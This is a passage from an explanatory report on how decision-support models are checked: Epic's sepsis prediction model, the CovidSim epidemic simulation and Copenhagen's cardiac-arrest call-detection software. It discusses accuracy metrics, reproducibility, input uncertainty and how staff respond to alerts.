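Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, so this time its figures were about right for two of the four systems and too low for the other two. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 0.07 to 0.14.

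Most alerts were still false. At Michigan, 410 of every 10,000 encounters involved sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags 246 of them. Of the other 9,590, it wrongly flags 17%, or about 1,630. The positive predictive value is therefore

246 ÷ (246 + 1,630) ≈ 0.13

Over the four months of the Michigan study, this comes to about 51 flagged patients a day, seven of whom developed sepsis. Counting each patient once understates the work, because one patient can set off several alerts.

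MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than at OHSU, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Copying a threshold from another hospital system is risky. Under these settings, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would show this. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a tuned version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston. They point out that the score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

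One threshold can also work very differently for different groups of patients in the same hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 with a threshold of 25 at three Tufts Medicine hospitals, also near Boston. The AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. But the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one, because few young patients reached a score of 25. About a third of the older patients without sepsis had a false alert. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% is imprecise, but it is low enough to justify investigation before a hospital chooses a single threshold.

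### Why the hospitals differ

The Michigan and OHSU data came from large referral centres, which treat many complicated cases. Emory and MetroHealth had more patients who arrived with sepsis or developed it soon after. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital. Earlier research also found hospital-acquired infections harder to predict.

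The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients without sepsis, because a model can easily score someone with sepsis higher than someone with a sprained ankle. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so their high AUROCs may be due in large part to patients whom no doctor would have suspected of having sepsis.

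A ward manager should therefore ask for the results on admitted patients. The drop to 0.75 reflects a harder comparison, closer to the one the ward's nurses have to make, and does not mean that the model works differently on these patients.

Local tuning helps with distribution shift, but it is hard to tell how much. All four systems in the main study tuned the model, so it has no untuned results for comparison. Tufts used the untuned version and still got an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, which suggests that much of the improvement over version 1 came from the new model itself.

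### How the design of the test changes the verdict

Most studies give each patient one score, usually the highest before sepsis or discharge. But a nurse has to respond to the current score without knowing whether a higher one will follow. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated each prediction instead of one score per patient, the AUROC for the same patients fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

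The per-patient method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so a false alarm two days earlier was not counted. For everyone else they used the whole stay, but those stays were short, which left little time for a false alarm. The median was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

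The AUROC of 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for a tuned model. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction looking 12 hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 at eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version. They also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which doesn't measure the model's ability to identify new arrivals as higher risk, though staff already know that they are.

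The time horizon, meaning how soon sepsis must follow for an alert to count as correct, has an even larger effect on the apparent number of false alarms. These are the numbers of high scores that staff would have to check to find one true case:

| Sepsis must begin within | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
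| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row. The first row is the relevant one if an alert means "start treatment now", but the last may be fairer if an alert only puts a patient on a watch list. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for two hours counts eight times in these figures. Staff would therefore not necessarily be interrupted 69 times, and a reviewer should also count the alerts that reach them.

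The Houston study shows how a long time horizon can mislead. The model's positive predictive value was 7.6% within six hours and 31.4% over the whole encounter, but the second figure includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun. Even the six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% overstates the model's performance, because the calculation counted 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts fell outside the window as not having sepsis. The 550 timely alerts amount to 10% of all 5,433 sepsis cases.

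Hospitals can reduce the interruptions by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. In the simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. At Tufts it cut the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could mute a later correct one. The harm in practice depends on what staff do after the first alert, and it is smaller than the 0.53 suggests if a nurse watches the patient closely from then on.

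The definition of sepsis is another choice. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same 198,494 encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

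For SEP-1, a vendor could truthfully advertise the figure of 0.94 even though 93% of alerts were false. A hospital that wants better quality scores should look at the SEP-1 row, even though Epic trained the model to predict Sepsis-3.

The Sepsis-3 definition, as these studies apply it, also depends on what doctors do. A patient counts as a case only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, so if the model flags a patient whose sepsis staff missed, the alert counts as a false alarm. When alerts are live, an alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a case, which makes the alert look correct.

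Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 went live, and took this as a sign that the effect was small. This is only partly reassuring, because version 1 alerts could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way. The results from Tufts and Mass General Brigham are better evidence because both ran the model silently, so no alerts could influence anyone. Their per-patient AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.89, within the range of the four live systems.

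Finally, the main study left out many of the earliest cases. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. This excluded between 9.8% (Emory) and 30.1% (Michigan) of sepsis cases. At Michigan, the 60% sensitivity therefore applies to only 69.9% of cases, and the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.699). The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no warning. But a hospital with a slow laboratory would miss more cases this way, and could improve the model's coverage by speeding up its blood tests.

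### Whether version 2 still follows the doctors

Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the model's warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. This is a large improvement on version 1 and the study's most important result for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

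The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues found no loss for Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. They conclude that there was no significant decline, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. However, precision rose, so the restriction may have changed which patients were compared. Version 2 still uses medication and procedure data, so a reviewer should find out exactly which data it uses and repeat the test locally.

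### Testing at a small hospital

Wong and colleagues advise every health system to validate the model on its own patients. The safest way is to run it first without showing clinicians its output, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. A small hospital may not have enough patients for this. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires about 370 sepsis cases, or more than 11,000 encounters at the average sepsis rate in the four-system study.

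The Mass General Brigham group includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases in five and a half months, enough to measure sensitivity only to within nine or ten percentage points. They would need about 20 months to reach 370 cases, and by then the patients or the model might have changed. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones, which would be better than using a figure from a large teaching hospital. They could also learn how many alerts to expect per shift from even a few weeks of running the model silently, because counting alerts does not require sepsis cases.

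### Whether patients do better

An accuracy study compares a model's scores with patients' diagnoses. It cannot show whether staff acted on an alert, whether treatment started sooner or whether anyone survived because of the alert. Wong and colleagues note that they did not design their study to measure deaths.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department. Staff saw a warning flag for some patients but not others, and the system also alerted a pharmacist to the flagged cases. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without. Over 28 days, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the other group, and antibiotic use did not rise. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*,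 the pharmacists valued the system most.

This may be consistent with the finding that version 1 was no better than chance before treatment began. A patient can wait a long time between a doctor's first suspicion and the first dose, and an alert that only repeats the suspicion may still prompt a pharmacist to speed up the drug. So although leakage makes a model worse at discovering cases, its alerts may still be useful. However, the trial took place in one hospital and cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study elsewhere in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

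Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared one hospital before and after it began using the score, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. Epic cites this result and the faster antibiotics in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The result on deaths deserves much less weight than the one on antibiotics. Cull and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating, and Dutta and colleagues point out that it identified sepsis from billing codes when staff may have been noticing milder cases.

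Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases and 20 deaths in one year. The next year it has the same number of each, but staff are more alert and also record 50 patients with mild cases, two of whom die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the hospital has not saved any more lives.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), finds that recent research does not support the claim that sepsis tools reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays. It rates most of the evidence as weak, so a benefit remains possible. Version 2 is more likely than version 1 to provide one because it more often warns doctors before they act.

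A trial of version 2 would also have to count harm to patients without sepsis. At the Michigan threshold, the model would flag about 44 of them each day. If only one in ten of those received unnecessary antibiotics, that would be more than four people a day, compared with seven correct warnings. Some of the correct warnings would be about patients whom staff were already treating.

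## An epidemic simulation in the United Kingdom: checking reproducibility and uncertainty

CovidSim, the epidemic model that Imperial College London used to advise the British government in March 2020, is a simulation, not a machine-learning system. Its developers wrote down how they thought a virus spreads, and the computer works out the consequences. We include it because outside reviewers tested it in two different ways and reached different verdicts. A Cambridge researcher reran the code and confirmed its results. A team led from Amsterdam and London varied its inputs and found that the predicted number of deaths could change severalfold.

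Neither could begin by comparing predictions with outcomes, as hospitals did for the sepsis model. The epidemic had barely started when the government needed advice, so there were few outcomes to use.

### From simulated people to a lockdown

CovidSim simulates a population person by person. It places people on a map according to population density and gives them contacts in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Whether an infected person infects a contact depends partly on chance, and some infected people need intensive care or die. The user can add measures such as isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households or closing schools, and compare the resulting numbers of deaths.

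*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry by the head of the Imperial team, explains why this level of detail helps. Simpler models only count how many people are susceptible, infectious or recovered, so they have to treat most measures as a general cut in contacts. A model with individual households can represent one family staying at home, but it needs more computing and has more inputs to estimate or guess.

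The team adapted CovidSim from an influenza model of 2005 and 2006 and published its results in Report 9 on 16 March 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, the model suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing, and people have cited it as one of the main reasons for the lockdown soon after. The model was not the only evidence, as Ferguson says the government's modelling committee asked at least two academic groups, and nearly always three or more, for comparable work throughout the pandemic.

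### Complaints about the code

Imperial did not publish the code at first, and software engineers later criticised it. David Richards, co-founder of the technology company WANdisco, called it a "buggy mess" and said that his industry would fire anyone who wrote such code, according to a Daily Telegraph report relayed by Medical Brief. But John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who spent some weeks tidying the code, says in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* that it did better in automated checks than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were generally in parts that were not in use.

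Carmack knew the code well, but he was not an outside reviewer because he had helped to improve it. Untidy code makes mistakes more likely and harder to find. Somebody had to test Report 9's numbers to learn whether it contained mistakes, but according to Ferguson, independent code review is uncommon in this field and is rarely part of peer review.

### Rerunning the simulations

Stephen Eglen of Cambridge co-founded CODECHECK, a project in which an independent person runs the code behind a scientific paper and certifies what they could reproduce. The checker follows the authors' instructions and reports problems to them instead of fixing them (Nüst and Eglen, 2021, *CODECHECK*). This usually takes two to five hours, not counting the computer's time. The CODECHECK certificate for Report 9 is dated 29 May (CODECHECK, 2020).

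Eglen reran all the simulations on a Cambridge computer and summarised them with two scripts that Ferguson supplied. The resulting files were identical to Ferguson's. But both men had used a newer version of CovidSim, so Eglen also compared his results with the figures published in March. Most of the differences were under 5%. Imperial College London gives three reasons for them: the new version no longer varies unpredictably between runs, it uses slightly different population data, and the new figures are averages of ten runs, whereas Report 9 used one.

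The certificate therefore covers a rewritten program. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) reproduced Report 9 exactly with the original version, but only on the Azure cloud service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and they did not look for the cause because Imperial no longer supported that version. Imperial says the new version gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows if the user fixes the random seeds (the numbers that start the sequence of chance events) and the number of parallel threads.

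How closely a rerun must match the published results depends on the program. Another Imperial paper, on 11 European countries, used code without a fixed random seed, so an exact match was not to be expected. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, accepted "very good agreement" instead. It is best to settle the tolerance before the rerun, when nobody knows which answer it would favour.

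Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and the standard text of a CODECHECK certificate states that the check does not establish whether the original analysis is correct. A rerun reproduces any mistake in the code. The Dutch probation service's OxRec software would have passed such a check, because rerunning it would have swapped the two formulas again.

The word "verification" can obscure this limit because it is used in two senses. Nüst and Eglen use it to mean that the code generates the output its authors say it does, while Ferguson uses it for a harder test, whether the code correctly solves the model's equations. He thinks a full proof is rarely feasible except for the simplest epidemic models, and suggests partial checks, such as giving the same inputs to different models or simplifying a case until the answer is known in advance. For example, if every simulated person is immune, nobody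 should fall ill.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Edeling and colleagues carried out their study for a Royal Society programme that supported pandemic modelling. They took the model as given and used uncertainty quantification to estimate how much its predictions would change if its inputs were somewhat wrong. They also used sensitivity analysis, a method bank validators use too, to estimate how much each input contributes to that change.

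CovidSim's input files contained 940 numbers. Testing every combination was out of the question, since even three values for each of 19 inputs would take 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. The researchers had a budget of 3,000 runs per scenario, and used a method that spends them where they make a difference:

1. With advice from the Imperial team, they set aside inputs that did not apply, such as those for vaccination. They varied 60 of the rest at some point.
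2. They gave each of these a range, based on data or expert opinion, and treated all values within it as equally likely. The latent period, between catching the virus and becoming infectious, ranged from 3 to 6 days. Report 9 had used 4.59.
3. They started with a single value for every input and fitted a simple formula that imitated the model's output. They then ran the model with new values of one input at a time and measured how far the formula was from the model's actual answer.
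4. Where the gap was largest, they added those runs and refitted the formula. They repeated this many times, and also tried new values of several inputs together.
5. After three exploratory rounds, they kept every input that the method had selected for extra values at least once. There were 19, and they varied all of them in the final runs.

An input that hardly affects deaths produces almost no gap, so the method uses few runs on it. Because the method begins by changing inputs one at a time, it could overlook an input that matters only in combination with another.

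"19 of 940" also overstates how wide the search was. The method picked 19 from 60, after people had ruled out the other 880. Many of the 880 were unused and could not have mattered, but the other choices relied partly on the judgement of the team under review. The researchers published the full list and the reason for each exclusion, so others can challenge the choices.

Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the latent period, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effect of social distancing on contacts. The last two concern behaviour, so a government with this result in March 2020 would have had good reason to survey how quickly people were isolating. The predictions varied far less when the researchers changed only the random seeds, which determine chance events in the simulation, than when they changed the inputs.

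### What amplification by 300% means

The researchers tested two scenarios from Report 9. In both, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing when weekly admissions to intensive care pass one threshold, and lifts these measures when admissions fall below another. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic.

| | Strict scenario | Loose scenario |
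|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start / end the measures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the strict scenario, it was about 20% for the inputs and about 61% for the predictions. The "300%" refers to the ratio between these figures, which is roughly three. It does not mean that the predictions were 300% too high. Because all 19 inputs varied at once, it also does not mean that changing one input by 1% changes deaths by 3%.

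Epidemics magnify small differences, so amplification isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Raising R0 by only 8%, from 2.4 to 2.6, more than doubles the number of new infections after ten rounds of unchecked spread. A model that suppressed this effect would look more robust but would be less accurate.

The results also depend on the input ranges the researchers chose, so an amplification figure is hard to judge without knowing where those ranges came from. *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020), from CWI, the Dutch institute where Edeling works, says that they adjusted inputs by up to 20%, but some ranges were much wider. The delay before isolation ranged from half a day to three and a half days and averaged two, whereas Report 9 had assumed one. This probably helps explain why the average prediction in the strict scenario was almost double the figure from a single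 run with Report 9's inputs, although a few ranges had the opposite effect.

### Predictions and actual deaths

Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. With varied inputs, the model could produce five or six times as many, though with low probability. The real death toll was still higher than the predictions. The loose scenario was closer to the data but did not match it either. According to CWI, Report 9 predicted about half the actual deaths in the scenarios most like the government's real policy.

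A single run of the loose scenario reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the same model reached that number in under 200 days. A minister who saw only the single run could have thought there was more than a year to prepare.

Varying the inputs covers only parameter uncertainty, such as not knowing the true latent period. There is also uncertainty about the model's structure. CovidSim did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes, where a significant share of the British spread took place, and changing the latent period does not add them. Finally, the scenario may be wrong. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the epidemic must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed, which would make the predictions too low even with a perfect model of the disease.

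The researchers also tried to correct the scenario by estimating realistic thresholds from hospital data. They found that this hardly improved the fit, but the test may contain a mistake. They multiplied a seven-day rolling average of 1,987 hospital admissions by the 12% of patients who went to intensive care, and used the result, 238, as a weekly number. A rolling average is normally a daily figure. If this one was, the weekly threshold should have been about 1,670, and the test shows little about whether realistic thresholds would have improved the fit.

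### The modellers' reply

Ferguson distinguishes forecasts, which estimate what will happen, from scenarios, which explore what would happen if a government took certain steps. Governments rarely do exactly what the modellers assumed, so he thinks scenarios should not be read as predictions. Edeling and colleagues largely accept this. They stress that Report 9 never claimed it would match the number of deaths in the following months, and that its main message was the need to combine several measures. Ferguson supported their study and answered their questions, and two of the researchers, Edeling and Crommelin, later wrote that their results were an argument for error bars, not against modelling.

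The reply is fair about the death toll, but scenarios need error bars too. Report 9 varied R0 and the thresholds but gave only one run for each combination, with no range for the other inputs.

The study did not test whether the uncertainty changes which option looks best, which is what matters most for a decision. As a rough check, six times 8,700 is about 52,000 deaths, roughly a tenth of the half a million that the model projected if the government did nothing. Uncertainty about these inputs was therefore very unlikely to make inaction look safer, but it could easily have reversed a closer choice, such as whether to act at 60 intensive care cases a week or at 100. A reviewer could test this by running every option with the same sets of inputs and counting how often each performs best.

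Ferguson relies more on comparing independently developed models, which was the government committee's main method of validation. Such comparisons can expose a structural fault that rerunning one model or changing its inputs would not reveal. They work less well if all the models leave out care homes or rely on the same few early estimates of how deadly a new virus is.

The argument about scenarios has continued. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the Covid-19 Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The Inquiry had used work by Ferguson's team to conclude that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. Nobody can check that number against a death count, because the earlier lockdown never happened. Readers have to judge it by its assumptions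 and by how much it changes when those assumptions change.

### Using both kinds of review

For most decision-support models, it makes sense to start with the rerun, because it takes little effort and there is little point in studying the inputs of a program that gives different answers on different computers. The reviewer can then check the code against the published method, as the Dutch inspectors did, and vary the inputs over ranges that people other than the developers helped choose.

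Suppose a hospital with 100 intensive care beds has a model that forecasts 80 patients at the peak. Rerunning the model with the same inputs gives 80 every time. But the inputs are uncertain by 10%, and the model amplifies this threefold, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 30%, or 24 patients. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance that the hospital will run out of beds.

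## Cardiac arrest detection in Copenhagen emergency calls: checking how people use the advice

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested whether accurate warnings change what dispatchers do. The software it used analyses calls to 112, the emergency number, and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial, showing them its alerts made no clear difference to what they did.

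When a person's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, then explain how to give chest compressions (CPR). The service had been missing about a quarter of arrests until the ambulance arrived. Arrests are hard to recognise partly because the patient may gasp, which a caller can mistake for normal breathing. *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a slide presentation by the regional emergency service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, gives an example. A relative first thinks the patient is breathing, then describes gasps that sound like snoring, and the alert appears two seconds later.

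The Danish company Corti built the software, which turns the conversation into text and recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the caller says the patient is unconscious and then mentions blue lips, the probability rises, and an alert appears once it passes a threshold. The software ignores background noise. An earlier version used it, but passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like gasping and set off false alarms.

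In 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, the software detected 84% of cardiac arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had. Its median detection time was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software detected a possible arrest, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw the alert and could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor. In the other, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not show it to the dispatcher.

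The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and excluded 4,588. Most of these were false alarms, and the rest included repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR. This left 654 cardiac arrests confirmed by the Danish cardiac arrest registry.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
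| Mean time to alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Mean time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after the software did, whether or not they could see the alert. In 22 calls, they did not recognise the arrest even with a correct alert on the screen.

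The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit from the alerts, since these counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition of about −2 to +7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, based on the software's advantage in the 2014 recordings. But dispatchers in the hidden-alert group already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

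The design also hid two possible harms. The researchers excluded false alarms from the main comparison, which left out any effect on callers whose relative was not in cardiac arrest. They also randomised only calls that the software had flagged, so they could not tell whether dispatchers became less alert when no warning appeared. Reduced alertness would matter because the software missed 15% of arrests.

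The software analysed only 75% of the calls during the trial because the servers were too small. It detected 85% of the arrests in those calls, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the software would have detected about 64% of arrests across all calls (0.85 × 0.75), fewer than the dispatchers did.

### Why a better detector changed so little

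Distribution shift does not explain the result, since the software's sensitivity was about the same in the live calls as in the old recordings. But a retrospective test counts every correct alert as a success, even if the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway. In use, the gain in recognition is roughly

gain = m × h

where m is the share of flagged arrests that dispatchers would otherwise miss, and h is the share of those in which the alert changes the dispatcher's mind. In the trial, m was about 9.5%. The observed gain of 2.6 points therefore implies that h was about 27%, or eight of 30 patients, and chance could account for all eight.

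One reason m was small is that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients. Both relied on the caller's words, and the dispatchers could also hear background noise. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more of the 1,110 arrests, a gain of about five percentage points.

The low h is easier to understand from a dispatcher's position. The service had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw about 40 alerts in 16 months, and about 33 of those were false. Dispatchers saw about 70 false alerts for every alert about an arrest they would otherwise have missed. Unlike the sepsis model's alerts, these were hardly an interruption, at two or three a month. But they gave a dispatcher little chance to learn that the software was sometimes right when the dispatcher was wrong, especially as ambulance crews had no structured way to report back.

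Checking an alert also takes up some of the software's 20-second lead. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol in which the dispatcher responds to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. This takes longer if the caller has to go back to the patient.

Dispatchers may have been wrong to ignore the alerts, though. About two thirds of the false alerts were for calls that received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. The researchers estimated that acting on every alert would have increased emergency dispatches by 1,519 (2.7%), or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised, which a service with spare ambulances might accept.

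Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They gave one-hour sessions at four staff meetings and ran a month's pilot. More training might raise h but can't raise m.

### When people follow wrong advice

The dispatchers often disregarded correct advice, whereas Dutch probation staff may have relied too much on a faulty score. Experiments suggest that people's experience with a system partly determines whether they rely on it too little or too much.

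*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

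The first ten suggestions these radiologists received were all correct. About eight of a Copenhagen dispatcher's first ten alerts would typically have been false, so it isn't surprising that the dispatchers were more sceptical.

Training may help people catch errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised simulation in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training assessed written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). For example, if the less advanced residents had accepted half of the wrong estimates, the more advanced ones would have accepted about 8%. The size of the effect is very uncertain with 20 participants, and people can slow down more easily when reading a case than when handling an emergency call.

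It matters both when people ignore correct advice and when they follow wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. Dispatchers have an advantage because they can check an alert by asking two questions.

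A reviewer should therefore measure how often staff correct a wrong judgement after correct advice, and how often they abandon a correct one after wrong advice. An overall rate of agreement, like the 78% for OxRec, measures neither. To measure both, the reviewer can run a simulation in which staff record a first judgement before they see the advice. Recording it may itself make staff less suggestible, so the results are worth comparing with those of a group that sees the advice immediately.

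### How the Z-Inspection team worked

In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) assessed the Copenhagen tool with Z-Inspection, a process for applying the EU expert group's ethics guidelines to a particular system. About 30 people took part in the main meetings, including philosophers, cardiologists and other clinicians, lawyers, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives.

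To protect its independence, the team checked members for conflicts of interest, kept Corti out of the analysis and signed no confidentiality agreement with the company. As a result, it could not inspect or retrain the model. It received anonymised trial data, without the audio, and confirmed the published results.

The team was less independent of the emergency service. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the service's work on the tool, and Helle Collatz Christensen co-authored both the trial and the assessment. Zicari and colleagues call the team independent but also describe the work as a "self-assessment" that independent experts carried out jointly with the tool's main stakeholder. The insiders could explain the tool in detail, but it would have been better if they had answered questions and let others write the conclusions.

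The assessment had several steps:

1. The team wrote scenarios of use, setting out what callers, dispatchers, paramedics, families and the vendor each wanted and how they would interact with the tool.
2. It compared claims about the tool with the evidence. The retrospective study supported the claim that the software detected arrests better than dispatchers, but the trial did not show that it helped them.
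3. Four working groups, covering ethics, law and healthcare, healthcare alone, and machine learning, separately described the problems in their own words. Working apart reduced the risk that one view would dominate.
4. The groups matched each problem to the guidelines' four principles and seven requirements. For example, they placed the concern about accents under fairness, then under the requirement for diversity and non-discrimination, and finally under "avoidance of unfair bias".
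5. They merged the results into ten issues and nine tensions, meaning conflicts between values, such as privacy against accuracy.

Zicari and colleagues left the next step, verifying the claims and ranking the issues by urgency, for a later paper, so most of the 2021 findings are questions to investigate rather than confirmed faults.

### What the assessment found

The last column suggests how a reviewer could follow up each finding.

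| Area | Finding | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The software missed more arrests when the caller was not beside the patient | Record the caller's location for every confirmed arrest and compare the shares missed |
| Safety | Nobody had justified the balance between missed arrests and false alarms, or measured survival | Count arrests found and ambulances sent at several thresholds; run a survival trial across several cities |
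| Explanation | Dispatchers could not see what had triggered an alert | Show the triggering words to half the dispatchers in a simulation with correct and false alerts |
| Languages and accents | The software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect | Compare sensitivity by language, with dispatchers' own results alongside |
| Responsibility | It was unclear whether dispatchers had to justify ignoring an alert, or who was liable for a mistake | Write a rule before launch and have Danish lawyers check it |

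The software's Danish language model handled other languages in some calls but not in others, and nobody could explain why. Dispatchers often speak English or German, so they did not necessarily have trouble with the same calls as the software. The team learned of this problem in a workshop and should have measured it, but did not. Copenhagen has about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year. If one caller in ten spoke little Danish, a year's calls would include about 100 such arrests, enough to measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within eight percentage points.

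The team pointed out that making dispatchers obey every alert might save more lives, but would take away their control over decisions they were still responsible for. A patient harmed by a mistake would also struggle to prove that the software was defective, because its workings were a trade secret.

The team's first recommendation was to explain the alerts, for example by showing which words had triggered them. This may help less than it seems, because the dispatcher has just heard those words and has little time to read. In their 2022 follow-up, Amann and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the assessment, note that an explanation can misrepresent how a complex model reached its answer, and can make errors harder to spot by giving people more to process. They conclude that the value of explanations depends on the system, its users and how well others have validated it.

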